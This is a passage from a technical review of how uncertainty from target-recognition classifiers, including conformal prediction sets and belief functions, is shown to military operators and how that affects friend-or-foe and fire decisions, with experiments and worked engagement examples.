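where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the person distinguishes better between the two groups, and a lower $c$ means the person is readier to shoot. For example, someone who engages 84% of enemies and 16% of friends has a $d'$ of 2 and a $c$ of 0. Someone who engages 93% of enemies and 31% of friends has the same $d'$ but a $c$ of −0.5. With 100 targets of each kind, the second person would engage 9 more enemies and 15 more friends.

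Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, ran a simulation for Canada's defence research agency in which participants played an infantry soldier and tried to shoot only enemies. Participants could recognise enemies by uniform, equipment, behaviour and the response of an identification system. In some blocks of trials, the researchers made the appearance or behaviour of one side less consistent. This had no significant effect on how well participants distinguished enemies from friends ($d'$), but it changed their bias towards or against shooting ($c$). They became slightly readier to shoot when the enemies' cues varied and considerably more reluctant when the friends' cues varied. The experiment changed the targets, not the display, so it gives only indirect evidence about how people would react to a display that shows uncertainty.

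Riveiro and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, did vary the display. They divided 22 experienced air traffic operators into two groups and asked them to identify and prioritise targets in an air-defence scenario, a setting in which operators have a few minutes for each decision. There were 119 targets. One group saw ordinary sensor data. The other also saw how uncertain the data were:

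- thicker lines for less accurate readings, such as altitude
- a semi-transparent circle around each target's uncertain position
- a number between 0 and 1 for the quality of the track.

Operators who saw the uncertainty identified more targets as "hostile" or "suspect" and assigned higher priorities. They also needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification. They took no longer and reported no higher workload, but they were no more confident, and the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms did not differ significantly between the groups. Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts assume the worst when safety is at stake and they see uncertainty.

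The lack of a significant change in false alarms is not very reassuring. Extra "hostile" labels must go to real threats or to harmless aircraft, and an experiment with 22 people could easily miss a moderate increase in either. If operators reacted the same way to a prediction set, they might treat a track labeled "strike aircraft, airliner" as a strike aircraft, even though the designer had hoped the second name would make them pause.

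Experience may also affect how people react to uncertainty. In one study that Chung and Wark review, inexperienced US Marines were more likely to wait when they were unsure of an enemy's position and strength, while experienced Marines took about as long to decide however uncertain they were. In another, with 52 Marines, the experienced group acted faster than the inexperienced one early in a simulated battle, when little was known. Later, with more information but less time, the experienced group was no faster but chose better courses of action. The Marines were deciding on manoeuvres, not identifying targets, but the results are a reason to test any new display on both novices and experts.

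### Soldiers with about three seconds

In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) studied much faster decisions. They recruited 36 active-duty US soldiers for a virtual-reality experiment and analysed results from 29, excluding the others for reasons such as discomfort, very poor performance or drowsiness. In each trial, a virtual soldier appeared 50 or 75 metres away and walked briskly towards the participant, who had to decide from the camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. Some targets wore a pure pattern, and others wore a blend containing 65% or 51% of the correct one. Participants also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

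Every participant used three displays:

- **Box:** a frame around the target, with no assessment.
- **Bar:** the same frame, with a bar above it that filled up as the estimated chance of an enemy rose.
- **Dots:** the same frame, with a row of ten dots that showed the estimate in tenths.

The estimate came from a simulation, not a real classifier. It changed ten times a second and grew more accurate and less uncertain as the target approached. Participants had no fixed deadline, but they earned points, and a small share of trials ended early when an enemy target opened fire. Participants answered after 3.3 seconds on average. A programming error added a delay of about a second for distant targets, so the researchers did not compare response times between displays.

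Gardony and colleagues found little evidence that either the bar or the dots changed the overall error rate. They had expected both displays to improve accuracy, with the dots working best. Participants misidentified 27% of targets in pure camouflage, 30% of those in the 65% blends and 48% of those in the 51% blends, where they did little better than guessing.

The displays may have affected which mistakes people made. The next table covers targets in pure camouflage. A wrong "enemy" answer means the participant mistook a friendly soldier for an enemy.

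| Display | Near: "enemy" answers wrong | Near: "friendly" answers wrong | Far: "enemy" answers wrong | Far: "friendly" answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 10% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
| Bar | 10% | 27% | 39% | 39% |
| Dots | 5% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

With the box alone, "enemy" answers were more reliable than "friendly" answers at both distances. Gardony and colleagues think that the soldiers' training had taught them to avoid friendly fire, so they called a target an enemy only when they were fairly sure. With the bar or dots, this caution remained for near targets but disappeared for distant ones. The researchers conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not see the target well.

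If so, the extra trust may have done harm. For distant targets, the share of "enemy" answers that were wrong rose from 18% with the box to 33% with the dots, while "friendly" answers became hardly any more reliable. The timing could explain this. A target walking briskly covers only about five metres in 3.3 seconds, so participants often answered while the machine's estimate was still close to its least accurate, which may be when they relied on it most.

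This evidence is weak. The 95% intervals for the 18% and 33% figures overlap (6% to 34% and 20% to 47%), so chance could explain the difference. The researchers also did not directly test whether soldiers' caution differed between displays. The 39% figure for wrong "enemy" answers with the bar may be a misprint, because it falls outside its reported interval of 1% to 22%.

### Numbers, icons and labels

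Designers must also decide whether to show uncertainty as a number, a picture or text. In an experiment on driving and navigation, Selcon gave people a probability for each option. Clearly different probabilities made people faster and more confident, but nearly equal ones made them slower. The scores for the ambiguous aircraft, 0.48 for strike aircraft and 0.30 for airliner, might therefore speed up an operator's choice, while scores of 0.40 and 0.39 might delay it. Both effects would be unhelpful if the operator needed to check another cue in the first case and had no time to spare in the second.

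Pictures may work better than numbers for a choice between friend and foe. Chung and Wark describe experiments by Finger and Bisantz in which people judged radar contacts using 13 icons that changed gradually from a hostile symbol to a friendly one. People who saw only the icons made better decisions than people who saw the probability as a number, with or without an icon. Adding the number to the icon may have given people too much to take in. This is a reason for caution about printing a score beside every member of a prediction set, although the experiments had only two possible answers and a set of aircraft types would usually involve more.

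*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025), a small study, tested two ways of showing a target-recognition aid's confidence about each target on a military map. One used text labels that were always visible, and the other used dots that users had to hover over to read the details. Users understood the situation best with the labels, which ensured that they read all the relevant probabilities. The simulation paused at decision points for researchers to question the users, so the result is less informative about decisions under continuous pressure. It does suggest that the second name in a prediction set should be visible from the start.

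### How a prediction set would differ

The bar in the Army experiment is the easiest display to compare with a prediction set, because it covered only two classes. Suppose a conformal system included in its set every class with a softmax score of at least 0.15, as in the earlier aircraft example. The table shows what a soldier would see on each display as the score for "enemy" rose.

| Score for "enemy" | Bar | Prediction set |
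|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% full | Friendly |
| 0.20 | 20% full | Friendly, enemy |
| 0.50 | Half full | Friendly, enemy |
| 0.80 | 80% full | Friendly, enemy |
| 0.90 | 90% full | Enemy |

The set would show the same two labels for every score from 0.15 to 0.85. This would hide the difference between a target that is probably friendly and one that is probably hostile, but it would also prevent a soldier from treating an unreliable 80% as permission to fire. The set would also have a coverage guarantee, which the bar lacks. The bar's reading is reliable only if its scores are calibrated.

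A coverage guarantee would mean very little for the "basis for assessment" panel, because the panel covers both possible hypotheses. The panel was useful because it gave reasons for each. A prediction set, however, removes unlikely aircraft types without giving reasons for keeping the others. An officer who saw "strike aircraft, airliner" would not learn from the set that the aircraft's altitude fitted both types, or that an electronic friend-or-foe query might settle the matter.

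The air-defence display used by Riveiro and colleagues showed which measurements were poor, so an operator could look for better ones. The operator still had to work out what a doubtful altitude implied about the aircraft's identity. A classifier with a prediction set would do that step, but it would show the operator a list of possible identities instead of the measurements.

A designer could combine the two by placing a short prediction set among the quick-look panels and the evidence for each label further down the screen. The coverage guarantee would apply only to the labels. The system could include "airliner" at the promised rate and still give bad reasons for it, or omit the cue that would have identified the aircraft. The designer would have to test the reasons separately, with officers under the same time pressure as at sea.

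## Set-valued outputs in military recognition software

A softmax classifier divides a total score of 1 among individual classes, even when the sensor cannot distinguish two of them. Belief functions, from Dempster-Shafer theory, can also assign part of the total to a group of classes. If a radar return fits both a fighter and a bomber, the system can assign 0.6 to "fighter or bomber". Giving each type 0.3 instead would imply that they are equally likely, which the radar return does not show.

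These numbers are called masses, and they add up to 1. They give two figures for any class or group X:

$$\text{bel}(X) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq Y \subseteq X} m(Y), \qquad \text{pl}(X) = \sum_{Y \cap X \neq \emptyset} m(Y)$$

Belief, bel(X), is the mass that specifically supports X, and plausibility, pl(X), is the mass that does not contradict it. If "fighter or bomber" has a mass of 0.6 and "airliner" has 0.4, then "bomber" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.6. This wide gap means the evidence leaves much uncertainty about whether the aircraft is a bomber.

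### Combining two sensors

*A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* (2015), a report from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, works through an example with two sensors. The report uses letters for the platform types, and the version below replaces them with a transport and a strike aircraft. The second sensor cannot distinguish a friendly transport from a neutral one. The system multiplies each pair of masses and assigns the product to the identity consistent with both sensors' readings.

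| First sensor | Second sensor: hostile strike aircraft (0.4) | Second sensor: friendly or neutral transport (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly transport (0.7) | Conflict, 0.28 | Friendly transport, 0.42 |
| Hostile strike aircraft (0.2) | Hostile strike aircraft, 0.08 | Conflict, 0.12 |
| Neutral transport (0.1) | Conflict, 0.04 | Neutral transport, 0.06 |

The conflicting products add up to 0.44, and methods differ in what they do with this mass:

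- **Dempster's rule** discards it and divides the rest by 0.56, which gives 0.75 for friendly transport, 0.14 for hostile strike aircraft and 0.11 for neutral transport.
- **Yager's rule** moves it to the whole list, meaning that the aircraft could be any of the listed types.
- **The transferable belief model** keeps it as a separate mass for "none of the listed identities".

Dempster's rule assumes that the list is complete. The Australian report warns that if the list is incomplete, the system could declare a friendly aircraft hostile. Farrell illustrates the problem with two doctors. One thinks a patient has a migraine (99%) or a stroke (1%), and the other thinks it is allergies (99%) or a stroke (1%). Dempster's rule gives stroke 100%, while the transferable belief model gives it 0.01% and leaves 99.99% for something neither doctor considered.

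Conflict can also be large when the object's type is on the list. Two sensors that both assign 0.7 to strike aircraft and 0.3 to airliner agree completely, yet their conflict is 0.42. A faulty sensor can also cause conflict. The warning can disappear before it reaches the operator, because the transferable belief model converts masses to probabilities to support a decision. According to the Australian report, this step in effect treats the list as complete again. In the earlier two-sensor example, friendly transport returns to 0.75, so the operator would need to see the conflict of 0.44 separately.

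### The Johns Hopkins method

In 2022, the technical journal of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published Farrell's combat identification method, which is based on the transferable belief model. It is meant for distant targets, for which evidence is sparse and often arrives late. The method arranges identities in a tree. In one version, "air" divides into civil and military fixed-wing aircraft and civil and military helicopters. Each source of evidence can support a group at whatever level it can distinguish. For example, a speed estimate might assign a belief of 0.9 to all fixed-wing aircraft as a group and 0.1 to missiles.

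The method also handles tracks that cross. Suppose one track has a mass of 0.9 for hostile and 0.1 for civilian, another has the reverse, and the system cannot distinguish them after they cross. Farrell writes that systems have usually either labelled both tracks unknown, which discards what was known, or left the labels alone, with a 50% chance that they are wrong. Farrell's method multiplies each mass from one track by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the set containing both identities. Each track then has 0.09 for hostile, 0.09 for civilian and 0.82 for "hostile or civilian". If a sensor later assigns 0.9 to civilian for one track, the system can identify that track as civilian and infer that the other is hostile.

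Farrell objects to showing the operator every identity that has significant belief, because a busy operator may have to evaluate the estimate quickly. The method names the parent group instead, provided that this loses little detail. If $p_i$ is the probability of each specific type, and $q_i$ is what it would be if the group's probability were spread evenly over its members, then

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \text{loss} = 1 - e^{-D}$$

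Naming a group of two types loses nothing if each has a probability of 0.5, but the loss is 0.31 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The designer sets the highest acceptable loss. The loss, which Farrell calls a Type II error, measures lost detail, not how often identifications are wrong.

Farrell's objection also applies to prediction sets, and for "fighter or bomber" a group name such as "military fixed-wing aircraft" may well be better. A group name works badly for "strike aircraft or airliner", because their only shared parent in the tree above is "air", which hides the distinction that matters most. If the two were equally likely, the loss would be 0.5, so a stricter limit would block that name and the operator would see both types instead.

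A belief function can represent ignorance, but it has no guaranteed error rate, because nothing in the method ensures that an identity with a mass of 0.9 is right nine times in ten. A conformal set has a stated coverage rate, but it looks the same whether the evidence supports two types equally or cannot distinguish them at all. A designer could combine the methods by using the fused probabilities as conformal scores and calibrating them on tracks of known identity, which would require enough labelled tracks, including some that had crossed.

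### Conformal sets from a few hundred aerial images

*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) tested how well conformal sets work with little data. The images came from drone videos of seven kinds of civil event, including fires, floods and traffic collisions, with 386 used for training, 261 for calibration and 112 for testing. The table shows averages over 50 random splits of the data for a small network, MobileNet, and a much larger one, ResNet. The plain score is 1 minus the softmax score.

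| Network | Conformal score | 80% target: coverage | 80% target: set size | 90% target: coverage | 90% target: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | Plain | 81% | 1.14 | 91% | 1.75 |
| MobileNet | APS | 92% | 1.86 | 95% | 2.48 |
| MobileNet | RAPS | 92% | 1.91 | 95% | 2.59 |
| ResNet | Plain | 80% | 1.06 | 89% | 1.62 |
| ResNet | APS | 89% | 1.70 | 93% | 2.29 |
| ResNet | RAPS | 89% | 1.69 | 93% | 2.45 |

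The plain score came close to its targets with fewer than two classes per set. APS and RAPS exceeded theirs, probably because they add classes until the running total reaches the cut-off, and the last class usually takes the total past it. The RAPS penalty shortened sets a lot on 1,000 classes but did not help much with seven.

With MobileNet, the plain score and a 90% target, coverage fell to 83% in the worst of the 50 trials, although some of the spread between trials comes from having only 112 test images. Temperature scaling made MobileNet's scores more confident and ResNet's less confident. At the 90% target, it shortened MobileNet's APS sets from 2.48 classes to 2.30 but lengthened ResNet's from 2.29 to 2.50.

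These results are encouraging for a designer with few labelled images. But each trial drew its calibration and test images at random from the same collection, so the experiment did not test what happens when conditions change.

### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected as the radar moves, and software can recognise vehicles in these images. Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, built prediction sets for this task with a user-chosen error rate. They used only a small amount of measured radar data for training and calibration, and considered problems both with and without unknown targets. A set containing only known types is always wrong for an unknown target, so the error rate can hold for such targets only if "unknown" is a possible answer.

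The public radar collections make it hard to check coverage for each vehicle type. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), the MSTAR collection has 3,671 training and 3,203 test images of ten vehicle types. Hundreds of these images may show nearly the same object from slightly different angles, because the radar recorded each type at nearly every degree around the compass and only two of the ten types include more than one variant. So although about 320 test images per type seems ample for calibration, coverage measured on them might not hold for a vehicle of the same type with different equipment.

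Simulated images could fill the gap. The SAMPLE collection pairs 1,345 measured images with simulated ones, made as realistic as possible using detailed information about the real vehicles. A military would often lack such information about an enemy's vehicles, so its simulations would probably be less accurate. *Advancing SAR Target Recognition Through Hierarchical Self-Supervised Learning with Multi-Task Pretext Training* (2025) still lists scarce labels and the differences between synthetic and measured images among the field's main difficulties.

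### From simulated scenes to real ones

In 2026, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested this gap with camera images in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, where "SAR" means search and rescue, not radar. A robot's classifier had to recognise four kinds of terrain in small patches of each image. The researchers calibrated the sets on 16,673 patches from a simulated disaster area and tested them on 11,413 patches from photographs of a real version of it.

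At coverage targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, ordinary conformal prediction returned every class for every patch, so the sets always contained the right answer but were useless. The classifier was right for only about 60% of patches. When it was wrong, it still gave nearly all of the score to one class, which often left the true class with a score close to zero. Meeting the coverage targets required a cut-off so loose that it included every other class too.

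The classifier was only 60% accurate on simulated images and 58% accurate on real ones, so the useless sets were due mainly to its concentrated scores, not to the change of scene. Softening the scores before calibration produced shorter sets at the 80% and 90% targets but not at 95%. Only a method that kept adjusting its target during use gave informative sets at all three levels.

### Objects that the software never detects

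A classifier labels an object it is given, but an object detector must first find the object, and any object it misses gets no prediction set. If a detector misses 10 of 100 vehicles and the sets for the other 90 have 90% coverage, the right type appears on the screen for only 81 of the 100.

Copley, Finlay and Hiett (2024), in *The Uncertain Object*, studied this problem for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One motivation was Tyche, a small British military satellite launched in August 2024, which has limited computing power and bandwidth. The researchers trained two small detectors, one on satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 metres and one on drone images of floating objects.

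The type of detector they used, YOLO, first proposes thousands of boxes per image and then discards those with low scores. Copley and colleagues used conformal risk control to choose how many to discard. Like the limit on counterfactual harm described earlier, this method controls an average loss instead of coverage:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{share of objects missed}] \le \alpha$$

The method works for any bounded loss that falls as the system keeps more boxes. The researchers tried limits of 30%, 40% and 50% for the satellite detector and 10%, 20% and 30% for the drone detector. Even the strictest satellite limit would let the system miss three objects in ten. Both detectors gave some real objects scores close to zero, so keeping those objects would also mean keeping a great many false detections. Copley and colleagues note that missed objects are generally the most serious error in intelligence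 work, but that too many false alarms frustrate analysts.

They also enlarged the boxes so that they would contain the whole object at a chosen rate. With an 80% target on satellite images, many boxes hardly changed, although a poor detector can require much larger ones. Copley and colleagues' guarantees cover missed objects and box positions, but not the type of object inside. A designer who wanted to show a set of vehicle types would have to calibrate the set separately.

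A detector can also appear to improve because it labels less of the scene. In the search-and-rescue study, a second program labelled 6.0% of pixels in simulated images but 1.0% in real ones. On the real pixels that the researchers could score, it was 98.5% accurate, compared with 54.0% in simulation, and its confidence matched its accuracy much better. Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend reporting both a program's accuracy and how much of the scene it labels. For a military system, the share of objects found is at least as important as the coverage of the sets.

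### New sensors, weather and theatres

New sensors, weather or theatres can break the exchangeability that the coverage guarantee needs, and the sets may not get longer as a warning. The most direct remedy is to recalibrate on labelled cases from the new conditions. This worked for the tumour classifier moved to new clinics, but it took 1,000 images. In combat, the cases with a confirmed identity might not be typical. A unit can easily confirm the identity of its own aircraft but may never learn the identity of an aircraft that turned away. Sets calibrated mostly on friendly aircraft could have much lower coverage for hostile ones.

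If only the proportions of classes change, the designer can reweight the old calibration cases. Each case gets the weight

$$w_y = \frac{\text{share of class } y \text{ in the new area}}{\text{share of class } y \text{ in the calibration data}}$$

Suppose airliners make up 5% of 380 calibration tracks but half of the traffic in a new area. Each of the 19 airliners would count 10 times, and each of the 361 other tracks about 0.53 times. The weighted tracks would give about as much information as 72 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for weighted samples, so coverage would be less certain. The designer must also know the new proportions and assume that each type looks the same as before. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* extends such weighting to groups of classes, so a designer could give civil aircraft extra weight because mistakes about them are serious as well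 as because they are common.

Reweighting can also correct for changes in the images themselves, by giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones. Argüello Ron and colleagues tried this, but their prediction sets still included every class. Their program for estimating the weights distinguished simulated images from real ones almost perfectly, which suggests that few simulated images closely resembled the real ones.

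The method that did give useful sets, adaptive conformal inference, changes its error rate after each case, much as the system in the shape-counting experiment adjusted its cut-off:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here miss is 1 if the last set omitted the true class and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the steps. With a 90% target and the study's γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the working error rate by 0.009, which makes later sets longer, and each success raises it by 0.001. The method needs no estimate of how conditions have changed but, like the shape-counting system, it depends on quick feedback. It also controls only the long-run average miss rate, so the system could omit the right type several times in a row just after an attack begins, then offset those misses with long sets on quiet days.

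### Deliberate deception

An enemy can also choose inputs to make the system fail. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* describes attacks on radar recognition by an attacker who knows nothing about the target system and designs disturbances using only simulated images.

Such attacks can break the coverage guarantee. In *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023), sets with a 90% coverage target contained the true class less than 80% of the time on all three test datasets when the inputs were adversarial. An existing defence raised coverage above 95% but made the sets much larger. The paper's method kept coverage within about two percentage points of the target with smaller sets than that defence.

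An enemy might instead corrupt the training data. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a defence by Scholten and Günnemann that trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions. This defence provably protects against altered inputs and poisoned training data.

These guarantees generally depend on a limit to how much the attacker can change the input. Assuming such a limit is reasonable for slight alterations to an image, but decoys, jamming and camouflage can change sensor data far more. An enemy could also fly a strike aircraft along a civil air lane at an airliner's speed. The radar data would be accurate, but a classifier that relied on route and speed could leave "strike aircraft" out of the set. Recalibrating on past cases would help only until the enemy changed tactics again.

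### Types missing from the list

A prediction set drawn from known classes cannot include an unknown one. If one track in ten is a drone and "drone" is not a known class, 90% coverage on the known classes becomes 81% overall. Larger sets cannot raise overall coverage above 90%, because even a set containing every known class omits the drone.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that conformal prediction can be fairly good at detecting unfamiliar inputs if its score measures how unusual an input is for every class. But it warns that a version that must return a single label can give unfamiliar inputs very high confidence. That version may base its confidence on how firmly it can rule out the other classes, and it can rule out nearly all of them for an unfamiliar input such as a drone.

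Radar researchers have therefore built systems that can label a target "unknown". In *Open set SAR target classification*, Zelnio and Pavy (2019) combined a neural network with a second method that rejects targets unlike those in the training data. A designer could calibrate such a rejection rule much like a prediction set, using labelled examples of known types to set the limit so that the system wrongly rejects, say, at most 5% of known targets on average.

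This calibration does not show how many unknown targets the system will catch. To estimate that, the designer needs examples of types left out of training, but a new enemy drone may look more like a listed aircraft than any of those examples did. An "unknown" label also gives the operator less information to act on than a set does, since the object could be a new weapon or a civilian aircraft that nobody listed.

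## Using a set to identify an aircraft against the clock

A warship's radar picks up an aircraft 20 nautical miles away, flying straight at the ship at 450 knots. At that speed, it will be overhead in 160 seconds. The classifier immediately shows the set "strike aircraft, airliner".

The crew cannot spend all 160 seconds on identification. Suppose a strike aircraft could release its weapon 7.5 nautical miles from the ship, the ship's missile flies at three times the aircraft's speed, and ordering and launching the missile takes 20 seconds. These figures are invented, like the others in this engagement.

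| Time | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 nautical miles | The set appears |
| 60 s | 12.5 nautical miles | Last moment to decide to fire |
| 80 s | 10 nautical miles | The ship's missile launches |
| 100 s | 7.5 nautical miles | The missile reaches the aircraft, which could now release its weapon |
| 160 s | 0 | The aircraft is overhead |

That leaves 60 seconds. Reading the set and recalling what each label implies might take 5 seconds, and the two officers who decide might need another 10 to agree. The remaining 45 allow three 15-second checks, such as an electronic query, a comparison with the civil air lanes, or a look at how the altitude has changed. A radio warning could take as long as two of these checks, because the pilot needs time to answer.

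Each additional nautical mile of detection distance gives the crew 8 more seconds. If the aircraft first appeared at 15 nautical miles, the crew would have 20 seconds, enough to read the set and make one check but not to discuss the result.

### How choice time grows with the number of candidates

Psychologists have a well-known formula for the time people take to choose among several responses. Under the Hick-Hyman law, the time T rises in a straight line with the uncertainty H, measured in bits:

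$$T = a + bH, \qquad H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

Here p is the probability of each possible signal, and a and b are constants that researchers measure for each task. With n equally likely signals, H is log₂ n, so every doubling of n adds the same amount of time.

In Hick's experiments in the early 1950s, one of ten lamps lit up and the participant pressed the matching key, using a different finger for each key. *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) reports that each extra bit added about 200 milliseconds. At that rate, going from two candidates to four would add about a fifth of a second. The increase can be smaller when the response matches the signal naturally. In a small pilot test described in *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing*, each bit added 31 milliseconds when people pressed the button that a light indicated and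 68 when they had to press the opposite one.

Practice also reduces the extra response time that larger sets require. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which it fell from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit over two months. Researchers disagree about whether practice can eliminate it. *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* notes that Hyman still found a sizeable effect after 15,000 trials.

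The law suits tasks like these because the signal determines the correct response, and the participant only has to recall a learned link. The set "strike aircraft, airliner" doesn't determine the correct response, so the operator has to look for evidence and weigh it. Liu and colleagues point out that the time needed to examine items one at a time is proportional to their number, while the time needed to compare every pair grows roughly with the square of that number. The table applies both patterns to the 15-second checks.

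| Candidates | Added by the Hick-Hyman law at 200 ms per bit | One check per candidate | One check per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 s | 30 s | 15 s |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 45 s | 45 s |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 60 s | 90 s |

With 45 seconds, the crew can check three candidates but not four. Under the Hick-Hyman law, removing one name from a set of four would save less than a tenth of a second, but the crew would save 15 to 45 seconds of checking. A designer who relied on the law would therefore greatly underestimate how much time long sets take. A crew that ran out of time might follow the machine, as deadlines encouraged people to do in the experiments on single recommendations.

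### One set, two decisions

Even if the crew has time to read the set, they may not know how to act on it. Hullman and colleagues argue that coverage does not determine a decision. With calibrated probabilities, a person can calculate the average loss from each action and choose the action with the smallest. A set and its coverage rate don't give enough information to do this.

A prediction set might include every aircraft type that scores at least 0.15. Suppose one track scores 0.75 for strike aircraft and 0.20 for airliner, while another scores 0.45 for strike aircraft and 0.50 for airliner. Military transport and helicopter share the remaining 0.05 in each case, so both tracks produce the set "strike aircraft, airliner".

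Assume for now that the scores are calibrated, that any strike aircraft on this course is hostile, and that no other type is a threat. Let wrongly holding fire cost 1 and wrongly firing cost C. If p is the probability of a strike aircraft, firing costs (1 − p)C on average and holding fire costs p. Firing is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+1}$$

The threshold is 0.67 if wrongly firing costs twice as much as wrongly holding fire, and 0.83 if it costs five times as much.

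| Probability of strike aircraft | Cost of wrongly firing | Average cost of firing | Average cost of holding fire | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Fire |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | Hold fire |
| 0.45 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.45 | Hold fire |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2.75 | 0.45 | Hold fire |

With a penalty of two, the crew should fire on the first track and hold fire on the second, but a crew that sees only the set cannot tell them apart. The crew should hold fire on both if the penalty is five, so seeing the probabilities would not change its decision. Probabilities help with this choice only if they can fall on either side of the threshold.

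Holding fire on the first track is uncomfortable, because three in four such aircraft are strike aircraft. In practice the crew would probably look for more evidence, which Hullman and colleagues treat as a further action with its own drawback. Suppose the crew spends 15 seconds on a query that 90% of harmless aircraft answer, and that 10% of strike aircraft send a false civilian reply. On the first track, silence raises the probability of a strike aircraft from 0.75 to 0.96, and a reply lowers it to 0.25. On the second track, silence raises it from 0.45 to 0.88, and a reply lowers it to 0.08.

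With either penalty, the best rule for both tracks is now to fire if the aircraft doesn't reply to the query and hold fire if it does. The table shows how much the query saves.

| Probability of strike aircraft | Cost of wrongly firing | Lowest average cost without the query | Average cost with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
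| 0.45 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

A crew that saw only the set could follow the same rule and do just as well without the probabilities. In this example, a check that separates the two types helps more than knowing which type is likelier. This result depends on the query being informative. The query would be much less useful if many airliners failed to reply, if attackers often imitated them, or if the classifier had already used the reply in its scores.

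### Strategies for choosing from a set

If the crew has no time for a check, its decision depends on how it interprets the set. Hullman and colleagues list several strategies people might use. Suppose wrongly firing is twice as bad as wrongly holding fire, and the sets have 90% coverage. Before looking at the screen, the crew puts the chances at 60% for a strike aircraft, 15% for an airliner, 15% for a military transport and 10% for a helicopter. The table shows what the crew would conclude from the set "strike aircraft, airliner" under five of the strategies.

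| Strategy | Probability of strike aircraft | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use past records of what this exact set turned out to be (40% strike aircraft, say) | 0.40 | Hold fire |
| Share 90% among the members in proportion to earlier beliefs, and 10% among the other types | 0.72 | Fire |
| Do the same, but also count a type similar to a member, here military transport | 0.60 | Hold fire |
| Treat the members as equally likely and ignore other types | 0.50 | Hold fire |
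| Choose the action with the least bad worst case among the members | Not needed | Hold fire |

Two crews could therefore see the same screen, agree on how bad each mistake would be, and still make opposite decisions. The crew that fires treats 90% as the probability that this particular set contains the correct label, the misreading of average coverage described earlier. Using past records avoids that mistake but requires many confirmed cases for each possible set.

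Hullman and colleagues also describe a person with limited attention, who uses the set as a list of possibilities to investigate. This strategy suits the 60-second engagement best, because the person can use the set to plan the checks. A person who knew exactly how the radar data related to aircraft type would gain nothing from a set.

### Miscalibrated scores and cautious rules

Showing the probabilities may not solve the two-track problem, because classifier scores are often miscalibrated. Suppose only 60% of the aircraft that score 0.75 for strike aircraft are strike aircraft, and that wrongly firing counts as a loss of 2 and wrongly holding fire as a loss of 1. A crew that trusted the score would fire, even though the average loss is 0.80 for firing and 0.60 for holding fire. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of classes.

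Even a calibrated score reflects only the data the classifier used. An officer who knows that an airliner took off late and should be in the area has a better estimate than the classifier's score, and could make a worse decision by adopting that score.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) show in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that calibrated forecasts suit people who want the lowest average loss, while sets suit people who want a limit on the loss that holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If such a person knows only the set and its coverage, and the error rate is below 50%, the best strategy is the worst-case one in the table above. For each action, the person finds the highest loss among the members of the set, then chooses the action for which this loss is lowest.

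When the screen shows "strike aircraft, airliner", the worst-case loss is C for firing and 1 for holding fire, so the crew holds fire whenever C is above 1. The crew holds fire even on the first track with C = 2, where firing has the lower average loss.

A commander who thought losing the ship was worse than shooting down an airliner would set C below 1, and the same rule would instead lead the crew to fire on every track with this set. The decision depends only on which error the commander considers worse, however unlikely that error is.

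The worst-case rule also ignores types outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that an omitted type can be rare but catastrophic. They calculate the highest average cost that is consistent with the coverage rate. If an action's worst cost is $\ell_{\text{in}}$ among the members of the set and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ among the other types, the result is

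$$\text{worst average cost} = \ell_{\text{in}} + \alpha \max(0,\ \ell_{\text{out}} - \ell_{\text{in}})$$

Suppose the set contains only "strike aircraft" and α is 0.10. Firing incurs no loss if the set is right and a loss of C if it is wrong, so its worst average loss is 0.10C. Holding fire incurs a loss of 1. The crew would fire however large C was under the rule from Kiyani and colleagues, but would hold fire under Wang and Dobriban's rule if C were above 10. With 95% coverage, that limit would rise to 20. A commander who considered an attack on an airliner 50 times worse than a missed attacker would need more than 98% coverage before firing based on the set alone.

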